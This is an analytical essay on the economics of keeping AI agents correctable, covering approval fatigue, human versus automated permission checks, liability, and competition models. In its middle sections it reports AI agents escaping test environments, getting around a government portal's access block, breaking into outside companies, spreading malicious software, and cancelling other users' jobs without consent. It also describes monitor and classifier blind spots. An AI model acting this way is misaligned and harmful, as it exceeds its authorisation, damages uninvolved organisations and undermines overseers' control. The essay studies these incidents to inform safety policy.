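A 97% approval rate could come from careful review, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if that share concerned harmless actions. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Surveys give better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. About a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work read nothing. Salerno and colleagues warn that an agent shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness and deadlines. The developers Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to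 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make users much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than people who didn't (70% versus 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and can't establish causation, but they don't support the idea that better-informed users will be more careful.

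*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

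Even people who are trying to check an agent's work often miss its errors without realising it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

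Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden error (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with no error came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of that drop is very uncertain.

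Customers can only reward a developer for protection they notice. If users don't discover an error, or discover it months later and don't connect it with the agent, little of their loss reaches the developer through reduced demand (m in the illustrative model).

### People compared with an automated check

If people approve almost everything, removing the prompts may reduce control only slightly, and a good replacement could increase it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

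The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Effective correctability for these commands was therefore about 0.14 with a person approving every action and 0.89 with no person involved. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Using both checks would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, because testers blocked just six commands that the classifier allowed.

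The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want prompts removed. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have had the opposite effect. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

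The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it alone for high-stakes infrastructure.

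Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but nobody assigned users to a mode, and a model graded the harm. The flagged sessions may also differ between the two modes for reasons unrelated to the checks.

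People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model flagged for review. A third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

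| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 142 |
| A model screens, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 120 |
| The person's standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 |

People in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The two rates are not directly comparable. Yan's prompts were in plain language, the session was short, and participants had no coding to distract them. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the actions were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. Still, Yan's result makes it hard to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human oversight.

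In Yan's experiment, the number of prompts was a poor guide to how much control people had. Model screening removed almost half of the prompts and still blocked nearly as many unrequested actions. Standing rules removed about as many prompts, but the people who set them blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The difference between standing rules and model screening was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan assigned some late recruits to the standing-rules group without randomising.

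Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence supports this argument for long coding sessions with many technical prompts, but not the broader conclusion that asking people is pointless. A few clear questions at consequential moments may still be worth the interruption.

### Whose safety customers pay for

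Customers' preference for fewer interruptions partly matches society's interest, because the social optimum also counts users' time. If a classifier stops more harmful actions than a tired user would and takes less of their time, switching to it can benefit the customer, the developer and society.

Customers also want some kinds of control. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, and 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights. Developers can earn money by meeting these demands, and outsiders sometimes benefit too. For instance, limiting an agent's access to a company's files also protects that company's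 customers whose details are in them.

The overlap is smaller when the loss falls on someone else. Anthropic's severity scale for real sessions ranged from overwriting a scratch file, through deleting rows from a live database, to leaking a company's entire source code. These losses fall mainly on the user or the user's employer. The three prevented incidents that Anthropic describes from its own offices would have harmed Anthropic itself: a report published on a public site, the loss of hundreds of processors' worth of training work, and an excessive grant of administrator rights. Some of the classifier's rules protect other people, such as the rule against altering shared resources the agent did not create, but those people will often be the user's colleagues.

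The comparison of real sessions also counted only harm that users had not explicitly requested. That makes sense for a product meant to carry out users' wishes, but it leaves out harm that a user asks for, knowingly or not. If the receptionist tells the debt-collection agent to report every overdue account, a check that compares the agent's actions with those instructions could let through a report on the wrong Maria Lopez, because it may look like what the receptionist wanted. None of the studies here measured how often an automated check stops this kind of mistake.

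The closest evidence on users' concern for other people does not suggest that higher stakes for others make users read prompts more carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers surveyed, for six of the seven types of action. They may have had other safeguards, such as colleagues who test the system later, and "operational harm" may fall on their own employers.

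*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests, as one remedy, that the people who oversee an agent should not be the ones who gain when its output is approved, since they have a reason not to intervene. The ordinary user of a commercial agent both oversees it and gains from approving its output. For example, a receptionist who wants overdue accounts cleared has a reason to approve the agent's next step, because doing so clears one of them.

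A cheap, accurate classifier could instead check that a debtor's name and date of birth match the practice's records before the agent contacts a credit bureau. But staff at the practice would have to sort out the reports it stopped, and most of the benefit would go to Ms Lopez. Unless the practice expects to pay for such mistakes, it has little reason to prefer an agent that makes this check.

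## Harm to people outside the transaction

The developer of the debt-collection agent, like the dental practice, has little reason to add a check that mostly benefits people like Ms Lopez, unless it bears some of their losses. The fraction of such losses that the developer bears is the internalised share (l in the illustrative model). Break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 show how agents can harm outsiders and how much of that harm their developers bear.

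### The break-ins of 2026

All of these break-ins happened while a developer was testing its own models. The developer was therefore also the deployer and the user, and the organisations harmed had no part in the tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account belonging to a customer of a second company and took control of an application that a customer of a third company was running. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers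 and replace its credentials, according to IO+'s *AI agents on the loose* (2026).

The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Stopping the agents sooner would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents in the same kind of test, but on-call staff decided the run could continue. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, which interrupted the agents, but the people in charge of the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI resumed testing two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between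 July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19.

OpenAI already automatically monitored models' written reasoning on many training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI used the investigation period to make the monitors better at detecting this behaviour.

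An earlier break-in, on June 18, came to light later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian taxpayers are paying for a taskforce and a forensic investigation, while OpenAI faces official anger and a possible legal case.

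Only an interruption during the task could have prevented this breach. The portal's refusal was an obvious point to stop the agent or ask a person. According to the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days and took another 30 to notify the government, by email to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to checking the facts. Earlier notice would still have let the government secure the portal sooner.

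Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. A mistake in setting up a contractor's test environment had given Claude models unintended internet access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model carried on after concluding that the company was probably real. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour before the hosting site removed it.

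Faster interruption would have helped in different ways. Four separate test runs attacked the company with the database, so stopping the first might have prevented the others, if they did not all run at once. There was about an hour to act on the malicious software, and less to protect the systems that downloaded it early. The visible consequences for Anthropic were a large review and bad publicity. It disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*) and reported in October that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

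Meta announced in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company* reports that Meta blamed a setup error by Irregular, the contractor that also ran Anthropic's tests, and promised details later. Meta's initial statement gave too little information to judge how much the victim lost or whether stopping the model sooner would have reduced the losses.

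These cases are poor evidence of how often commercial agents harm outsiders. In OpenAI's tests, running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The cases are more useful for showing what happens after an agent does harm.

### How the developer avoids the cost

Suppose debt-collection agents send 1,000 false reports to credit bureaus. A hundred people lose $2,100 each because their loans become more expensive, and 900 lose $100 each, for a total of $300,000. Half of each group never find the false entry. Half of the rest blame the bureau or a clerk and never learn that an agent was involved. Bringing a claim costs $500 in time and fees, so nobody who lost $100 brings one.

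That leaves 25 people with claims worth $52,500. Even if every claim succeeds in full, the internalised share is only 17.5%. If all the victims knew what had happened, it would be 70%, and the remaining 30% would go unclaimed because the individual losses are too small. The numbers are invented to show how ordinary obstacles can combine to leave most of a loss with the victims.

Victims often depend on the developer to tell them about the harm. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's Claude models took place in April, and the company found it in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Two of the three organisations that the models breached had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian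 government did not notice that breach either, and that its investigation will examine why.

The logs that help a developer catch a misbehaving agent also record what the agent did to other people. If the developer must pay for every harm it discovers but not for those it misses, it may prefer to keep fewer logs or review them less. This incentive is not always decisive, since Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and published what it found.

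A victim who notices the harm still has to find out who caused it. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection on July 20, when they compared stolen credentials each had found separately. Ms Lopez would have no such records to compare.

Several parties may also share the blame. Meta pointed to Irregular's setup error, and a court might have to divide responsibility between the two companies. Some of OpenAI's agents found credentials and others used them. Because they all belonged to OpenAI, it made no difference to Hugging Face which were responsible. If the agents had belonged to customers of five developers, each developer could have argued that another's agent did the damage.

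Harm can also be spread so thinly that nobody has a reason to pursue a claim. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets. A scan may do no damage, but if each target's owner spent half an hour investigating it, at $60 an hour, the owners would lose $270,000 in total but only $30 each.

### Losses too large to pay for

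A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. It cannot lose more than it has, so harm beyond that amount does not affect how much it spends on safety. The economist Steven Shavell published the standard analysis of this problem in 1986.

An agent might have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. If constant monitoring cost $4 million a year and cut that chance to 0.2%, it would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year and be worth the cost to society. But a developer with $50 million in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so monitoring would save it only 0.8% of $50 million, or $400,000 a year, and it would do better financially to skip the monitoring and risk bankruptcy.

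A developer can make the right choice even if it could not pay for all the harm. If it is liable for all harm regardless of the care it took (strict liability), it buys the monitoring once its assets exceed $500 million, because monitoring reduces its expected payment by 0.8% of its assets, which at that level equals the $4 million cost of monitoring. If it is liable only when it failed to monitor (a negligence rule), the threshold falls to $400 million, because monitoring removes its whole expected payment instead of four-fifths of it.

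The problem is worst for small companies that build on someone else's model. A start-up can sell an agent almost as capable as a large developer's, and potentially as harmful, while holding a tiny fraction of the assets. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. The known damage from the 2026 break-ins appears well within what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could pay, so inability to pay is a poor explanation for those incidents.

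Even a wealthy developer cannot repair some losses. An OpenAI agent copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset would not erase any copies other people had made. A court can still award money for a loss of privacy or a death, and a large enough award gives the developer a reason to take care. But if a catastrophe disabled courts and governments, nobody could collect damages, even from a wealthy developer.

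Undo functions and later review do not help with irreversible harm, so effective correctability depends on stopping the agent before the harm occurs.

### Checking agents' work as a public good

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* bases its conclusion that companies check too little on a measure of the risk from unchecked work:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do. The verifiable share, s_v, is the fraction of it that people can afford to check. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. X_A is therefore the amount of unchecked work that departs from those intentions. For example, if agents do 1,000 units of work, people check 80% of it and τ is 0.9, then X_A is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 units.

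A company chooses its budget for checking, B, to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a

C(B) is the cost of checking, and ℓ is the price the company pays for each unit of X_A through liability, insurance or lost reputation. (It is different from l, which is a fraction.) The company raises its budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar in penalties.

To show the effect of a low price, suppose that L_a stays at 1,000 and τ at 0.9, and that each unit of X_A costs society 1. Suppose also that C(B) equals B and that the share checked is B/(1 + B), so extra spending brings diminishing gains. These choices are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With them, the company's best budget is 10√ℓ − 1.

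| Price per unit, ℓ | Budget, B | Share checked, s_v | Unchecked misaligned work, X_A | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, a company that pays a quarter of the social cost raises the total cost to about a quarter above the achievable minimum. If it pays 4%, the total is more than two and a half times that minimum. The damage comes mainly when the company pays a very small share, which is to be expected when victims rarely discover the harm or cannot trace it.

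Making a company pay for all the harm it causes would not solve the whole problem, because checking also produces knowledge that other companies can use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* classes records of rare failures, test suites and auditing tools as public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to charge for. A company that keeps its failure records private may gain an advantage over rivals, who then repeat its mistakes. Paying for its own harm would give it no reason to count the harm its records could prevent elsewhere.

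The 2026 break-ins support this part of the argument. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to start a review two days later, which found three break-ins. Irregular described Meta's breach as the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. If someone had found and published the problem after the first break-in in April, the later ones might not have happened. OpenAI did share what it learned, but only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

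The paper is less convincing about the cost of checking. It treats scarce human expertise as the main limit and warns that AI systems checking one another will miss the same mistakes. But in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, an automated classifier caught far more of them than people did. If such checks also work on subtler mistakes, companies could afford to check much more. The formula also counts every unit of unchecked misaligned work equally, so a badly formatted spreadsheet counts as much as a false credit report.

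### Agents that get in one another's way

Agents can also harm outsiders while doing ordinary work for different people who share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each user. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models. In the main version of the team, agents could message one another.

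In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each job was valued by how important its owner had made it sound, and the score was the total value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent scored 64%, while separate agents scored 30% when they could communicate and 7% when they could not.

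| Setting (Claude Opus 5) | Outcome measured | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of fixes merged in time, as share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Medical clinic, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

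In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents made room for their own users by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents cleared away less valuable work. A rule against interfering with other users' jobs would protect those users but might lower the group's total.

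Much of the loss came from poor default behaviour, not selfishness. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, many Claude agents offered urgent patients a later appointment or another alternative instead of moving a routine one. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. A developer could fix these failures without anyone having to pay for harm to outsiders.

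The joint orders bear more directly on correctability. An agent often paid before reading a message that contained another user's request. The paying agent's user had no particular reason to stop it, because the missing item was someone else's. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honored the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. The operator of a shared ordering platform could impose this rule on every agent, but a developer selling to individuals would be adding a delay that mainly benefits other developers' customers.

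### Do reputation and self-interest make up the difference?

Developers can suffer from a harmful incident even if no victim sues. Bad publicity may drive customers away, businesses may demand safer products, and an agent that attacks outsiders may attack its developer too. In the illustrative model, these losses make up for weak liability if they are large enough.

The Hugging Face case partly supports this. Other AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), and Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, delayed its research at what it called "significant cost", and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the agents unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept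 more false alarms than before.

Most of that spending did not compensate Hugging Face. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. However, who receives the money does not affect OpenAI's incentives. If the delay to its research cost OpenAI more than the harm it had caused, the incident cost the company more than full compensation would have. A developer that expected such costs from every incident could build in more control than is socially optimal.

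Customers seem to have had less influence over the tests than over the products. OpenAI's commercial models ran with safeguards that the tested models lacked, and the company emphasised that the incident had not affected customers' data. One would expect this if developers mainly protect the people who pay them. There is a good reason to remove safeguards when measuring how well a model can hack, because they would hide its true ability. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, which need not limit what a model can do.

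The agents also disrupted OpenAI's own systems, and on July 19 they gained full control of one of its research clusters. Monitoring would have protected OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, so indifference towards outsiders cannot fully explain the lack of it. OpenAI probably underestimated the risk. If a company bore more of the harm it causes to others, it would have more reason to investigate such risks, but it could still misjudge them.

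Reputation gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only if the harm might become public, and the damage to its reputation depends as much on how dramatic the incident is as on how much harm it does. The Medicare breach exposed aggregate statistics and file names, yet the prime minister complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic's more serious break-in brought no bad publicity until the company disclosed it. Publicity about a powerful model may also attract customers. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

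A large developer whose agent breaks into a well-known company can therefore expect its own losses to equal much of the harm, and perhaps to exceed it. A little-known developer whose agent sends false reports to credit bureaus has much less to fear, because a victim such as Ms Lopez may learn only that a lender has turned her down.

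## How competition between developers moves the choice

A developer that faces little risk from lawsuits or bad publicity may still worry about losing customers to another developer. It may make its agent less correctable because customers could leave for one that interrupts them less. But competition can also favor more correctability, since a firm whose agent causes fewer expensive accidents can take business from its rivals. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much a check inconveniences customers and who would bear the harm it prevents.

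### When a check drives customers away

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell debt-collection agents and each earns $10 million a year. Both agents make staff confirm a debtor's identity before reporting anyone to a credit bureau. If only one developer drops this check, its agent becomes quicker to use, and the developer takes $5 million of business from its competitor. Dropping the check also costs a developer $2 million a year in compensation for false reports. The table gives annual profits in millions of dollars, with developer A's first.

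| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **A drops the check** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Developers A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $3 million more by dropping the check, whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn $8 million each. If both had kept it, they would have earned $10 million each.

Dropping the check is profitable only because the $5 million of business gained exceeds the $2 million of compensation. If each unchecked agent does $8 million of harm to outsiders, the developer bears 25% of it. Both developers would keep the check if they had to bear more than 62.5% of the harm, so the law could stop this race without making them pay for all of it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then all at OpenAI, give a similar explanation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* for why drug companies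 do not race to the bottom on safety. They argue that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

A race between developers to drop the check on their agents can help or harm society. Suppose uninterrupted work is worth $3 million a year to each developer's customers. If each unchecked agent does $8 million of harm a year, society loses $10 million a year when both developers drop the check. If each does $2 million of harm, and the developers pay for all of it, society gains $2 million a year. The developers' profits are the same in both cases. As Askell and colleagues point out, a price war is also a failure of cooperation between sellers, but it benefits buyers.

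### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, by which they mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else.

| Condition | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | The probability, *p*, that the rival keeps its check |
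| Shared upside | Both do well if both cooperate | 10 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | 5 |
| Low advantage | Breaking ranks alone gains little | 13 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | 8 |

A developer should keep its check if 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 13*p* + 8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the other developer keeps its own. The second expression is always larger by 3, so trusting the other developer is not enough to make keeping the check worthwhile. Suppose an industry agreement fines a developer $4 million for dropping the check alone, but collapses if both drop it. The 13 becomes 9, and the developer earns more by keeping the check if *p* is above 75%. If the agreement also gives $2 million to a developer left keeping the check alone, the 5 becomes 7 and the threshold falls to 50%.

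Agreements like this have a mixed record. According to Askell and colleagues, the American nuclear industry's self-regulation is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties. AI companies would also have trouble telling whether a rival was complying, since safety work comes in degrees and much of it is hidden from outsiders. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad, which makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single encounter.

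The analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues call this a pessimistic scenario and cite research on other industries in which late entrants often did better.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

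A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at

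*s* = µ/(*en*)

with a ceiling of 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *e* set to 1.

| µ | Teams | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
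| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except at µ = 10 when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More information also tends to raise the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so it cuts corners when the second-place team is close. In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

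In this model, a disaster harms the winning team as much as anyone else. Developers can therefore take dangerous risks even when they stand to lose everything themselves, and the harm they impose on outsiders cannot explain why they do so. But the model fits the race to build more powerful AI better than the market for debt-collection agents, where a developer can lose customers one year and win them back the next. Precautions also never help a team win in the model, whereas a safer agent may attract customers in a market.

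People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but exposed the participant who chose it to a growing risk of loss. Participants' choices depended on what their opponent did, their fear of falling behind, and their attitude to risk. The participants were not running companies, and the risk they built up was their own, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about harm to others.

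*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best strategy whatever a rival does, arguing that it raises the risk to the racer and makes the rival more likely to race too. If developers came to believe this, the 13 in the payoff table might fall below 10. Each developer would then keep its check as long as it expected the other to do the same.

### When safety wins business

Competition can instead encourage safety, as in Tsoy's model of a provider and the competing firms that use its AI. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to penalties.

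The model has four stages. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. The provider and the firms anticipate the later stages, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last stage.

**Sales.** Accidents raise a firm's costs like any other expense. Its cost per unit sold, leaving out what it pays for access, is

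*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* and *k* are the amounts of safety data that the provider and the firm use in training. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The cost of accidents that training can prevent is *b*, β measures how quickly that cost falls as safety data increases, and *a* covers all other costs. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals.

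The table, derived from Tsoy's formulas, shows who gains and loses when one firm's training reduces its accident costs. It gives each gain or loss per dollar that this reduction adds to the industry's total profit, before subtracting the cost of the training. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

| Firms | Similarity of products | Gain to the firm | Loss to rivals | Gain to buyers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
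| 2 | 0.5 | $1.33 | $0.33 | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | $2.33 | $1.33 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 5 | 0.9 | $4.27 | $3.27 | $2.30 | $3.30 |

In every row the firm gains more than the industry does, so it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The last row is the only one where the firm gains more than the industry and buyers combined, so there it also invests more than would be best for the industry and buyers together. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the firms in that row use about twice as much safety data as would maximise industry profits, and about 14% more than would be best for the industry and buyers together.

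With more firms in the market, each sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent, so it uses less safety data, and competition does not make products safer. At a similarity of 0.9, each of five firms uses about 21% less safety data than each of two would. The level that would be best for firms and buyers falls even faster, so each of two firms uses slightly less than that level, while each of five uses more.

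**Bargaining and the provider's training.** The provider's safety training helps every firm at once, so it is more worthwhile when there are more firms. But bargaining gives the provider only part of the value it creates. If it charges a flat subscription fee and captures half of that value, and ρ is 0.5, it uses a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profits. If the firms also do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference and the final products are just as safe, but they spend money repeating work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The shortfall can make the final products less safe only when the provider does all the training. Even then, competition between the firms increases what they will pay for safety, which may offset the shortfall.

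Tsoy also considers competition between several providers. As long as firms find it costly to switch providers, competition lowers access fees but does not change safety investment. This result would probably not apply to approval prompts. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so no provider loses customers by being safer. That assumption is reasonable for training that reduces bad advice, but it rules out the main reason a developer might drop an approval prompt.

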